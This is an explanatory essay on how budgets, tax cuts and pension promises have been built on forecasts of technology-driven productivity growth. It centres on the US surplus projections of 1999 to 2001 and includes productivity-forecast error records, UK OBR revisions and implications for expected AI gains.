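# Budgets and long-term commitments built on expected technology booms: the track record and the case of AI

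## How a growth forecast becomes a commitment

In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes budget and economic projections for the US Congress, projected in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* that government surpluses would total $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. The projection was this high in good part because productivity had been growing so fast. A year later the Senate Budget Committee (2002) reported that the projection for the same years had shrunk by $4 trillion, although productivity was still growing quickly.

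Governments, pension funds and companies regularly commit money on the strength of growth that has not happened yet. A legislature cuts taxes because it expects a larger economy to refill the treasury. A pension fund promises benefits that only a good run in the markets can pay for, and a company borrows to build capacity for customers who have still to appear. Sometimes the growth never comes. In other cases it comes and the money falls short anyway, and to see why, it helps to separate the steps between a new technology and a bill that somebody has to pay. There are five links in the chain:

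1. Technology: the invention works and enough firms adopt it.
2. Productivity: those firms produce more for each hour of work.
3. Income: the gain shows up as higher total income across the economy.
4. Revenue or return: the particular payer (a treasury, a pension fund, a company) collects the share of that income it was counting on.
5. Commitment: the payer has promised no more than that share, on a schedule the money can meet.

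Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out the full argument from new technology to a tax cut in Senate testimony that same January (Greenspan, 2001, *Outlook for the federal budget and implications for fiscal policy*). He said that information technology had come to fruition and that growth in output per hour had roughly doubled from its old pace of about 1.5% a year. Real taxable income was growing nearly two and a half times as fast as in the previous decade, and capital gains on shares raised tax revenue further. He argued that the resulting surpluses justified a tax cut, because a government that had paid off its debt would otherwise have to start buying private assets. The budget outlook, he said, "rests fundamentally on expectations of longer-term trends in productivity".

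### Technology and productivity

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it changes most industries, as electricity did. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI has the three marks of such a technology: it applies widely, keeps improving and combines with other innovations. The largest gains often come late, because they depend on further inventions that the technology makes possible. Early effects on productivity are hard to find, as *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) points out, because firms first have to change their procedures, train people and build up whatever else the technology needs. A forecaster who is right about the technology can therefore be wrong by a decade about when the gains will arrive. Greenspan described the usual course as a slow start, an acceleration and then a slowdown, and he doubted that anyone could tell in real time which stage the economy had reached.

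Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain, and people often read it as technical progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, illustrates the difference with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers also dig a mile a day, using an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees, so his labour productivity is five times hers but his TFP is the same. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is higher than Alice's and Bob's.

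Forecasters need to distinguish productivity growth that comes from investment in equipment from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because equipment has to be bought and later replaced. Much of the productivity growth of the late 1990s came from heavy investment in computers, which wear out or go out of date sooner than most other equipment. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) noted that a larger share of future earnings would have to go to replacing them. CBO also estimated that underlying TFP grew 1.5% a year from 1996 to 2000, up from 1.1% before. About 0.2 points of that 0.4-point rise came from better productivity in making computers, and another 0.1 came from a change in the price indexes that government statisticians used, chiefly for hospitals and doctors. CBO treated the last 0.1 as temporary.

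A productivity gain may also be a one-off. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while the bulb spread, and once everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing at its old rate. General-purpose technologies have longer-lasting effects, but while a technology is still spreading, a one-time step up and a new trend look the same in the data. The White House's *Economic Report of the President* (2001) said the productivity speed-up of the 1990s was real and did not come from the business cycle, but might still turn out to be a move to a higher level followed by a return to the earlier trend.

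### From productivity to income

Total output is output per hour multiplied by hours worked, so output growth can slow even as productivity growth speeds up. In 2001, CBO projected that underlying labour productivity in business outside farming would grow by 2.7% a year through 2011, slightly faster than in the boom. But it expected hours to grow by only 1.1% a year instead of 1.4%, because the working-age population was growing more slowly, so projected output growth was 3.8%, down from 4.0%. Income can also fall for a while in a recession, when demand drops and people lose work, even though the technology is as good as it was the year before.

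Small differences in growth add up to large sums because each year's growth builds on the last. Over ten years, growth of 2.5% a year gives an economy about 10% larger than growth of 1.5%; over thirty years the gap is about 34%. In a $10 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States in 2000, a treasury that takes a fifth of all income would collect about $1.24 trillion more over the decade with the extra percentage point of growth. Only a quarter of this would arrive in the first five years. *Uncertainty in Budget Projections* (Winters 2001), a Congressional Research Service report, repeats CBO's warning that errors compound in the same way, since each year's estimate starts from the one before.

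### From income to the payer's own money

The share of national income collected in tax varies, so a revenue forecast depends on that share as well as on income growth. In January 2001, CBO and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made ten-year revenue forecasts within weeks of each other. CBO expected slower income growth, which lowered its forecast by about $300 billion relative to OMB's, but it also expected more tax from each dollar of income, which raised it by about $600 billion.

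Forecasters had already underestimated once how much tax the government would collect from each dollar of income. Winters recalls that in 1992 CBO projected a deficit of $322 billion for the year 2000, and the government ran a surplus of $236 billion. Very little of the swing came from new laws. The economy grew much faster than CBO had assumed, and rising incomes pushed many taxpayers into higher brackets, so revenue grew faster than income. Greenspan admitted in his testimony that nobody yet fully understood why income tax receipts had been so strong, but he suspected that the stock market had raised them. If he was right, a fall in share prices could cut revenue even if productivity did not change.

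The gap can be wider for other payers. A company may build the network its customers want and then lose the profit to rivals that built the same thing. If a pension fund pays too much for shares, it may earn little even when the firms prosper.

### The commitment itself

A tax rate or pension formula based on a forecast is a single rule that applies whatever happens, even though the forecast covers a range of outcomes. Presenting CBO's projection to the Senate in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, Anderson (2001) described it as a fan of probabilities that widens each year. His chart showed a small chance of a deficit by 2006 even with no change in policy.

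A commitment can fail because of timing even when the growth forecast is correct. In the invented economy, suppose the extra growth arrives exactly as expected and the government returns the full $1.24 trillion through a tax cut costing $124 billion a year. After five years, the tax cut has cost $620 billion and the faster growth has brought in about $316 billion, so the treasury has borrowed the remaining $304 billion. Later years make up that difference, but the plan includes no money for the interest.

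A mistaken forecast does more damage when it has led to a hard-to-reverse commitment, meaning a decision that law, contract, politics or sunk cost makes difficult to undo. In the same testimony that lent support to a tax cut, Greenspan advised Congress to phase in any long-term plan and to consider provisions that would limit it if the surplus or the debt missed specified targets. He considered unconditional measures prudent only if they were very unlikely to cause a deficit outside Social Security.

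### What growth does to public debt

For a government, the standard measure of whether its commitments are affordable is the debt ratio, which is government debt held by the public as a percentage of GDP. Each year it moves as follows:

change in debt ratio = debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is government spending minus revenue, leaving out interest, and here it is also a percentage of GDP. The interest rate is the average on the whole debt, so a change in market rates feeds in only as old bonds mature. Interest makes the debt grow and growth makes the economy grow, and the first term records which of them is winning. (Both rates must include inflation, or both must leave it out.)

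Suppose a country has a debt ratio of 100%, an interest rate of 4%, growth of 4% and a primary deficit of 1% of GDP. The first term is zero, so the ratio rises by one point a year and reaches 110% after ten years. Forecasters then announce that a new technology will lift growth to 5%. The first term becomes 100 × (−0.01) ÷ 1.05, or about −0.95. This almost cancels the primary deficit, so the ratio is projected to stay near 100%. The legislature then passes a permanent tax cut worth 1% of GDP, which raises the primary deficit to 2%. Even if growth does reach 5%, the ratio ends the decade at about 110%, the same as with neither the boom nor the tax cut.

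If growth stays at 4%, it ends at 120%. It also ends at 120% if growth reaches the forecast 5% but the interest rate rises to 5% too. This is possible because a boom that raises the return on investment can also raise the cost of borrowing.

### The boom of 1995 to 2000 and the crash

The surplus projections, pension promises and telecom investment boom all came out of the same few years of fast growth. US growth averaged 2.8% a year from 1974 to 1995 and 4.4% from mid-1995 to mid-2000, by CBO's figures, and trend labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.9%. The White House used the term "New Economy" for fast productivity growth, rising incomes, low unemployment and moderate inflation, which it attributed to mutually reinforcing advances in technology, business practice and policy. Information technology made up about 8% of GDP in 2000 but accounted for almost a third of output growth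 between 1995 and 1999.

Technology shares more than quintupled between the end of 1994 and the end of 1999, while other shares tripled, as Ferguson (2005) reported in *Recessions and Recoveries Associated with Asset-Price Movements*, speaking as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Investment in computers and other high-tech equipment averaged more than twice its 1994 level over those five years, while investment in other fixed capital rose about 15%. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index full of technology companies, more than doubled in the year before its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, according to Lahart (2003). By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114.11. The broader S&P 500 fell 44% over the same period, according to the Associated Press's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). Stockholders lost nearly $7 trillion between early 2000 and late 2002, according to the White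 House's *Economic Report of the President* (2003). That was about 70% of a year's GDP at the time.

Output fell far less. Real GDP dropped by 0.6% over the first three quarters of 2001, about a quarter of the usual drop in a recession, and then grew again. Ferguson attributed the mildness of the recession to healthy banks and quick cuts in interest rates and taxes. Productivity kept improving, and the White House argued that investors may have overvalued particular technology investments but were not wrong about the technology itself. The damage fell mainly on those who had relied on share prices, such as treasuries that taxed capital gains and pension funds that owned the shares, and on industries that had built too much. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress named telecommunications as one of these industries.

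### Growth expected from policy and from markets

Dynamic scoring and pension returns are also test cases for how a growth forecast becomes a commitment, though neither is purely a technology forecast. A dynamic score estimates a bill's cost, including its effects on the size of the economy and on interest rates, so the growth in it is growth expected from policy. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) lists parts of the tax bill passed by the House of Representatives in May 2025 that CBO expected to raise TFP, such as tax incentives for research. CBO expected other parts to lower it, such as immigration changes that would leave fewer people working in science and engineering.

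A pension fund's assumed return is the yearly investment gain it expects from markets. US public plans also use it to value the pensions they have promised. Part of that expected gain may rest on a belief about technology that other investors have already built into share prices, and when prices fall it can be very hard to tell which part of the expectation was wrong. Ferguson observed that it may be impossible to tell a bursting bubble from an honest forecast of a productivity boom that never arrives, since both can leave lower prices and too much capital in the favoured industry.

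## How well forecasters have predicted productivity growth

The long-run pace of U.S. productivity growth has changed three times since the Second World War, and forecasters missed each change. CBO's (2023) review of its own forecasts since 1976 found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.8% a year for the 25 years before 1974, then only about 1.5% until the mid-1990s. Growth exceeded 3% a year from 1997 to 2005. It averaged 1.4% from 2006 to 2022, and economists still do not fully understand why.

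Forecasters have erred in both directions. In the 1970s most expected productivity growth to continue at its post-war pace, so their forecasts of output growth for the second half of the decade were too high. In the late 1990s they expected slow productivity growth to continue, so their forecasts of output growth were too low and their inflation forecasts too high. After 2005 their growth forecasts were too high again.

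Productivity growth usually stays near the same average for a long time, so a forecaster who assumes the recent average will continue is normally right over a few years. The assumption is less reliable for long commitments. No period between shifts in that average has lasted longer than about 26 years, so every thirty-year commitment that has run its full term since 1948 has spanned at least one shift.

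### How large the errors are

CBO evaluates its forecasts of output, not of productivity alone, so its error figures also include the effects of recessions and other surprises. It calculates the error by subtracting average actual growth from average forecast growth. In an example from CBO (2017), the agency forecast in January 2000 that the economy would grow 3.3% that year and 3.1% the next. The economy grew 4.1% and then 1.0%. The forecast averaged 3.2% and actual growth averaged 2.5%, so the error was 0.7 percentage points, although the forecast for 2001 alone was 2.1 points too high.

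Three sets of forecasts go back far enough to compare: CBO's, the White House's, and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The root mean square error in the table measures the typical size of the forecast errors. CBO squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one root mean square error of the forecast.

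| Errors in forecasts of real output growth, in percentage points | Average error, two years | Root mean square error, two years | Average error, five years | Root mean square error, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | about 0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| White House | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Blue Chip consensus | about 0 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The two-year figures cover forecasts made from 1980 to 2021, and the five-year figures cover forecasts made from 1979 to 2018. CBO (2025) has since repeated the analysis and added another survey of professional forecasters to the comparison.

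CBO's average error is close to zero partly because years of forecasting too little growth offset years of forecasting too much. The sample also starts too late to include the forecasts of 1976 to 1978, which were among those that assumed growth would return to its post-war pace. Five-year forecasts are slightly more accurate than two-year ones because booms and recessions partly average out over the longer period.

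An error of 1.1 points a year is still large for anyone making plans. If forecasters expect growth of 1.9% a year and the economy grows 0.8%, it will be about 5% smaller after five years than they expected. Productivity growth sped up by about 1.5 points in 1997, so a typical error in a five-year forecast is about three-quarters as large as that speed-up. Forecasts for a single year are even more uncertain. CBO (2026) gave a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would fall between 0.5% and 3.9%.

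### Why forecasters notice a change late

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, examined the estimates of the productivity trend that forecasters published at the time. Economists now date the speed-up in productivity growth to between 1995 and 1997. The table shows three groups' estimates of the long-run growth rate, in percent a year, at the start of selected years. The Council of Economic Advisers is the White House's group of economists.

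| Start of | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

In early 1999 the Council's estimate had barely moved. CBO's peaked at 2.7% in January 2001, just before the economy shrank, and the $5.6 trillion surplus projection relied on that figure. By early 2004 all three groups had settled on a trend of 2.1% to 2.6%, two years before growth dropped to an average of 1.4%.

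The Council was also slow to recognize the slowdown of the 1970s. It put the trend at 2.8% in 1970 and cut it to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The size of the slowdown took about five years to become clear. Individual economists were no quicker to recognize the boom of the 1990s. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, after the boom had started, and Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

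Productivity growth is hard to forecast largely because it varies so much from year to year. Williams (2026) pointed out in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that growth in a single year can range from −2% to 7%, while the long-run average is just over 2%. Recessions and recoveries cause some of these swings. Edge and colleagues found that the usual year-to-year variation is about as large as the changes in trend that forecasters are trying to detect, so two or three good years are weak evidence that the trend has risen.

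Statisticians also revise the data, often by a lot. In January 1997, official figures showed that productivity had grown 0.7% in 1996, but two years later they showed 2.5%. The data available in January 2001, which included an estimate for the last quarter, put growth in 2000 at 4.4%. By January 2004 that figure had fallen to 2.8%. Economists using the latest data therefore saw no boom in 1996 and greatly overestimated growth in 2000. In late 1999 the government also changed how it measured output, which raised productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1994 and by 0.2 points a year for 1995 to 1998.

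Edge and colleagues showed that a very simple rule reproduces what forecasters did:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

This is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise. Each year the forecaster moves the old estimate 11.5% of the way toward the latest figure. The right fraction depends on how often the trend changes compared with how noisy the data are, and for productivity it is small.

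Suppose trend growth jumps from 1.5% to 3%, and actual growth is exactly 3% every year afterwards. The estimate of the trend rises to 1.67% after one year, about 2.2% after five and 2.5% after nine, roughly the length of the actual boom. If growth then falls to 1.4%, the estimate is still 2.0% five years later. Forecasts that follow the rule correctly are therefore too low for the whole boom and too high for years after it.

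If the rule reacted faster, using a fraction of 0.219 (nearly double the earlier one), it would have given 0.8% in 1997 and 3.2% in early 2004. Both would have been worse guides than the estimates published at those dates.

Williams, who is president of the New York Federal Reserve and helped write the 2004 paper, returned to the rule in May 2026. It had kept tracking the Survey of Professional Forecasters for two decades after he and his colleagues built it, including forecasters' slow recognition of the mid-2000s slowdown. He suggested that filtering past productivity data accounts for much of what forecasters conclude, not that they literally use the rule. He also saw the delay as a reasonable response to noisy data, not a failure of imagination.

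In the models of Edge and colleagues and of Williams, faster productivity growth eventually raises interest rates, but rates rise only gradually if people take years to recognize the faster growth. A government may therefore benefit from faster growth for a while before its interest costs rise, which makes debt look more manageable early in a boom than it will later.

Some economists think that detection can be quicker. *Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP growth* presents a model that uses many data series and allows the volatility of the business cycle to change. On the data available at the time, it picks up changes in long-run growth promptly, and it dates most of the US slowdown to before the recession that began in 2007. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew there was a slowdown to find when they built the model. A budget office would have to trust such a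 model's estimates before anyone could confirm them.

### Why a new technology can take decades to pay

Productivity growth is hard to forecast both because of data problems and because a technology can spread for a long time before it raises productivity. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth sped up about ten years later.

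The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had followed the same course. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about two more decades to reach half. At first, factory owners used a large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and place the machines in the order of the work. But many owners had no reason to replace their old factories while they were still usable.

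Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The reorganisation and retraining that a general-purpose technology requires are a form of investment, but national statistics mostly count them as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once they collect the benefits, which gives a J-shaped curve.

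A firm with 100 workers might sell 100 units a year. It moves ten of them off production to redesign the work around computers, and sales fall to 90. Measured productivity drops 10%, although the ten workers are building something useful. When the redesign is finished, they return to production and the firm sells 120 units. Statisticians then record a rise of one-third, from 90 to 120, but the firm is only 20% more productive than it was before the redesign.

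A forecaster who projects the recent average is too pessimistic at the bottom of a productivity J-curve and too optimistic on the way up. But the J-curve is a poor basis for a budget, because a technology that never raises productivity produces the same weak numbers at first. Even if the hidden investment is real, firms deduct most of it as a cost, so it lowers taxable profit in the short run.

Unmeasured intangible investment does not explain every slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected for the intangible investment linked to research, software and computer hardware, and estimated that TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction adds only about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth between those dates, far too little to account for the drop in labour productivity growth from over 3% to 1.4%.

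### Britain's postponed recovery

American forecasters have erred in both directions, while British forecasts have mostly been too high. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that has produced the UK government's official forecasts since 2010, expected for years that productivity growth would recover from the weakness that followed the financial crisis.

In March 2016, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast productivity growth of 1.4% that year, rising to 2% by 2019, down from its forecasts the previous November, according to City AM's *Productivity growth* (2016). The next year it reviewed its record and found that productivity had grown just 0.2% a year over the previous five years, as the BBC's *UK productivity growth to remain sluggish, says OBR* reported. In November 2017 it cut its forecast, expecting growth to reach only 1.2% by the end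 of the five-year period. In its long-term projections the following year, it still assumed growth of 2.0% from 2030-31 onwards.

In a March 2025 note, *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. Over ten years it had cut its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from about 2.2% to 1¼%. It also calculated that if trend growth stayed at its current rate of 0.3% a year, productivity in 2029 would be 3.2% below the main forecast.

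Small changes in assumed productivity growth have large effects on the budget. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*, published in October 2025, estimated that lowering the assumption by 0.2 percentage points a year would cost the government £14 billion in 2029-30, about what it would raise by adding 2p to the basic rate of income tax. If growth stayed low after that, the cost would rise by roughly £4 billion a year.

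The following month, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) lowered its forecast of average GDP growth over the next five years by 0.3 points, to 1.5%, because of weaker underlying productivity. Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that the OBR now expected productivity to grow by 0.7% in 2026 and 1.0% in 2030. On its own, the downgrade could have cut revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). The OBR said that the rebounds it had expected after the pandemic and the energy price crisis had "not materialised".

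Yet the OBR's forecast of tax receipts for that year rose, also by £16 billion, even before any new policy. It now expected higher wages and prices, and a larger share of national income going to wages and consumer spending, which the government taxes more heavily than the rest. With income tax thresholds frozen, rising pay would also pull more people into higher tax bands. The extra tax from each pound of income more than made up for the weaker productivity forecast.

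Forecast borrowing for 2029-30 still rose by £6 billion because the OBR raised its spending forecast by £22 billion. The government then announced tax rises worth £26 billion for that year and £11 billion of extra spending. This left the government a margin of £22 billion against its target for the current budget. The OBR revises its forecast for a year that far ahead by an average of £21 billion from one budget to the next, so a typical revision in the wrong direction could use up nearly all of that margin.

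### Optimism in official forecasts

The OBR's forecasters do not answer to ministers, yet they overestimated productivity growth for years. Forecasts can therefore be too optimistic without political pressure, though such pressure does seem to add to the optimism. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The others were the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa.

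On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overestimated growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons. American and British official forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the actual deficits. Both governments therefore kept forecasting that their deficits would end, but the deficits continued.

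Growth errors feed into budget errors. When growth was one point below forecast, the budget balance was about half a percent of GDP below forecast. Forecasts were more optimistic in booms. For each percent that output was above trend, the three-year growth forecast was too high by a further 0.7 points and the budget forecast by a further 0.3% of GDP. Forecasts were also too optimistic in slumps. Officials tended to treat booms as permanent and slumps as temporary, which is close to what the OBR did after 2008.

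Deficit rules did not make official forecasts less optimistic. Members of the euro area had to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and in booms their forecasts were more optimistic than other countries'. Frankel concluded that governments were meeting the target by adjusting the forecast instead of the budget. The exception was Chile, where independent panels controlled the forecasts instead of politicians and official forecasts showed no optimistic bias.

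Many of the three-year European forecasts in the sample cover 2001 to 2009, which ended in a severe recession that few people saw coming, so part of the measured bias is bad luck. But in a later comparison across 26 countries, official forecasts one and two years ahead were also more optimistic than private ones. In the United States, the White House likewise overestimated five-year growth by more than CBO did, by 0.5 points on average compared with 0.2. Some of the difference arises because the White House assumes that Congress will pass the president's budget, while CBO assumes that current law will stay in place.

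Frankel's leading example is the 2001 White House forecast of nearly $5 trillion in surpluses over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to pass long-term tax cuts and spending increases.

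## The US surplus projections of 1999 to 2001

The White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion, and CBO projected a larger total of $5.6 trillion for fiscal years 2002 to 2011. The government had run its first surplus since 1969 only in 1998, and CBO kept raising its estimates of future surpluses until the summer of 2001.

| CBO projection published in | Years covered | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
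| January 2000 | 2001–2010 | $3.2 trillion |
| July 2000 | 2001–2010 | $4.6 trillion |
| January 2001 | 2001–2010 | $5.0 trillion |
| January 2001 | 2002–2011 | $5.6 trillion |
| August 2001 | 2002–2011 | $3.4 trillion |

About $600 billion of the rise to $5.6 trillion came from moving the ten-year window forward, which dropped 2001 and added the much larger surplus expected in 2011. CBO published three versions of its January 2000 projection. The table shows the one in which the spending that Congress approves each year rises with inflation, as it does in the later projections. The other two versions assumed less of this spending and gave a ten-year surplus of about $4.2 trillion.

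### How CBO built the baseline

The $5.6 trillion surplus was a baseline projection, an official estimate of future revenue, spending and debt if current law stays in force. Congress measures the budget effects of new laws against this baseline. CBO stressed that it was not trying to predict what Congress would do.

In January 1997, CBO projected that the economy would grow by an average of 2.1% a year over the next ten years. By January 2001, it had raised its ten-year projection to 3.0%. About 0.3 points of the increase came from a change in the official statistics, which began to count software as part of GDP. *Uncertainties in Projecting Federal Budget Surpluses* (Lansing 2001) reported that growth 0.1 points lower in every year would cut the ten-year surplus by $245 billion. At that rate, the other 0.6 points of the increase added roughly $1.5 trillion to the projected surplus, or about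 a quarter of it.

The 3.0% projection relied on a productivity trend of 2.7% a year, which treated most of the boom's speed-up as permanent. Between July 2000 and January 2001 alone, CBO raised its growth projection by 0.3 points, entirely because it expected business capital to grow 5.2% a year instead of 3.9%. It expected this faster growth because of revised data, higher projected investment and a decision to give computers more weight. A computer is obsolete in a few years and has to earn back its price in that time, while a power-station turbine can do so over decades. A dollar spent on computers therefore adds more to each year's output than a dollar spent on turbines.

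The stronger economic forecast added $802 billion to projected revenue for 2001 to 2010. Over the same six months, CBO cut its growth forecast for 2001 from 3.1% to 2.4% because the economy was visibly slowing, but it expected the slowdown to be short.

CBO also expected federal revenue to remain unusually high as a share of GDP. Revenue reached 20.6% of GDP in 2000, far above the post-war norm, and CBO projected 20.4% for 2011. Most of the recent rise came from the individual income tax. Between 1994 and 2000, people's income tax bills grew about 11% a year while their taxable income grew 6.6%.

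To find out why tax bills were growing faster than the economy, CBO examined a sample of tax returns for 1994 to 1998. It attributed about 30% of the extra growth to capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares or property. Another 20% arose because wages and other personal income grew faster than GDP, and 6% came from retirement income and similar items. The remaining 44% came from higher average tax rates, because real income growth had pushed people into higher brackets and incomes had grown fastest among people already in the top ones.

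Taxable capital gains rose from $153 billion in 1994 to an estimated $652 billion in 2000, when the tax on them made up 12% of income tax receipts. CBO expected gains to return to their usual size relative to the economy. It projected that they would fall to $551 billion by 2007 and that the tax on them would fall from $129 billion in 2001 to $106 billion.

CBO was less concerned about stock options. An option lets an employee buy company shares at a fixed price, and the profit usually counts as wages. CBO estimated that options had brought in roughly $15 billion to $30 billion of income tax in 1999. It argued that a fall in option profits would barely affect the budget, because companies deduct the same amount from their taxable profits, so the Treasury would lose tax from employees but gain it from employers. CBO acknowledged that this offset occurs only if the employer has taxable profits.

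CBO had built a decline in capital gains into its revenue projection, and therefore denied that the projection depended on a strong stock market. It expected revenue to stay high because growing incomes would push more people into higher tax brackets, and because the thresholds of the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation meant to stop the rich from avoiding tax, did not rise with inflation. But it also assumed that the highest earners would keep the larger share of national income they had gained during the boom, so the projection was still tied to the boom.

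The law required CBO to assume that discretionary spending, the money Congress approves each year for things like defence, transport and education, would grow only as fast as inflation. This spending made up about a third of the budget. Under the rule, it would fall from 6.3% of GDP in 2001 to 5.1% in 2011. Labonte and Winters (2001), in *Projecting the Surplus*, a Congressional Research Service report, noted that this would be its lowest share since the early 1950s. Over the previous three years it had grown by 6% a year, more than twice the rate that CBO's baselines had assumed, according to Lansing.

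Falling interest costs accounted for much of the remaining improvement. CBO projected that net interest payments would drop from $223 billion in 2000 to $51 billion in 2011. By then the government would also earn $146 billion a year on the money left over after it had paid off all the debt it could. Together these changes accounted for more than $300 billion, nearly half, of the projected rise in the annual surplus from $236 billion to $889 billion.

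Each surplus reduced the debt, which reduced interest and made the next surplus larger. If the government used a surplus for something else, interest would be higher and later surpluses smaller. Labonte and Winters calculated that spending the entire $3.1 trillion on-budget surplus, which excludes Social Security and the Postal Service, would add $624 billion in interest over the decade. A fifth of that surplus therefore depended on Congress using the rest to reduce debt.

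### The pessimistic and optimistic cases

CBO published two alternative projections in the same report. In the pessimistic one, productivity growth returned to its 1974 to 1995 pace, and most of the earlier increase in tax bills that real income growth could not explain disappeared over five years. In the optimistic one, productivity grew a little faster than in the baseline, and tax bills kept rising relative to income for another five years.

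| | Pessimistic | Baseline | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend productivity growth, % a year | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Income tax as % of taxable personal income, 2011 | 13.3 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| Growth of federal health spending | 1 point faster | as projected | 1 point slower |
| Total surplus, 2002–2011 | $1.6 trillion | $5.6 trillion | $8.9 trillion |
| On-budget surplus, 2002–2011 | −$0.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $6.2 trillion |
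| Net debt, end of 2011 | $1.7 trillion | −$2.3 trillion | −$5.6 trillion |

Negative net debt means the government would own more financial assets than it owed. Both alternatives lay well within the range of CBO's past errors, and CBO said that even higher or lower surpluses were easy to imagine.

Neither case included a recession, which CBO modelled separately. It estimated that a recession like the one in 1990 and 1991 would lower the surplus by $63 billion in 2002 and $18 billion in 2003. Over the decade the loss would be only $133 billion, because the baseline already averaged out booms and recessions and CBO expected a strong recovery. This made the projection look much less vulnerable to a downturn than it turned out to be.

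### The fear of paying off the debt too soon

At the end of fiscal year 2000 the government owed the public $3.4 trillion. CBO projected that by 2006 the government would have paid off all the debt it could, leaving about $1.25 trillion. The largest part of the remainder was 30-year bonds, which would not mature until after 2011 and whose owners were unlikely to sell at a price the Treasury would accept. Once the rest was paid off, surpluses would accumulate as cash, reaching $3.2 trillion by 2011.

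Greenspan argued for a tax cut when he testified to the Senate Budget Committee on 25 January 2001, because he expected surpluses to pay off the federal debt. Nine days earlier, the White House's budget office had projected a surplus of $810 billion for 2011 alone. Greenspan doubted that the government could invest such sums in private assets without politics distorting the capital markets. He wanted the surpluses to shrink before the debt was paid off, and he preferred to shrink them through tax cuts rather than spending increases.

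His argument depended on the baseline being roughly right, because in CBO's pessimistic case the government would still be in debt in 2011. He also treated a large stock of public assets as a problem, although the government would soon need the money. The baby boomers would start to retire at the end of the decade, and CBO expected spending on Social Security and the two main health programmes to rise from 7.5% of GDP in 1999 to 16.7% in 2040. Labonte and Winters noted that even if the government saved the entire surplus, its assets would grow only until about 2030 and then run out within about 20 years, after which debt would rise to unsustainable levels.

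The Economic Growth and Tax Relief Reconciliation Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 7 June 2001, lowered income tax rates, added a 10% bracket, increased tax credits for children and repealed the estate tax. All these changes would expire at the end of 2010. CBO estimated that the act would cost $1.275 trillion from 2002 to 2011. In August, CBO cut the projected ten-year surplus to $3.4 trillion. Since May, new laws and the resulting interest costs had reduced it by $1.8 trillion, the weaker economy by $0.3 trillion and other revisions by $0.2 trillion. The projected on-budget surplus had fallen from $3.1 trillion in January to about $850 billion. CBO now expected the Treasury to finish paying off all the debt it could by 2010 instead of 2006.

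In October 2001 the Treasury stopped selling new 30-year bonds because it thought it could meet its borrowing needs without them. In its January baseline, CBO had assumed, for simplicity, that after 2002 the Treasury would issue no debt with a maturity of five years or more. But the government was back in deficit by fiscal year 2002, and in 2006 the Treasury started selling 30-year bonds again. The Treasury could reverse its decision on its own, while any change to the tax cut needed a new law.

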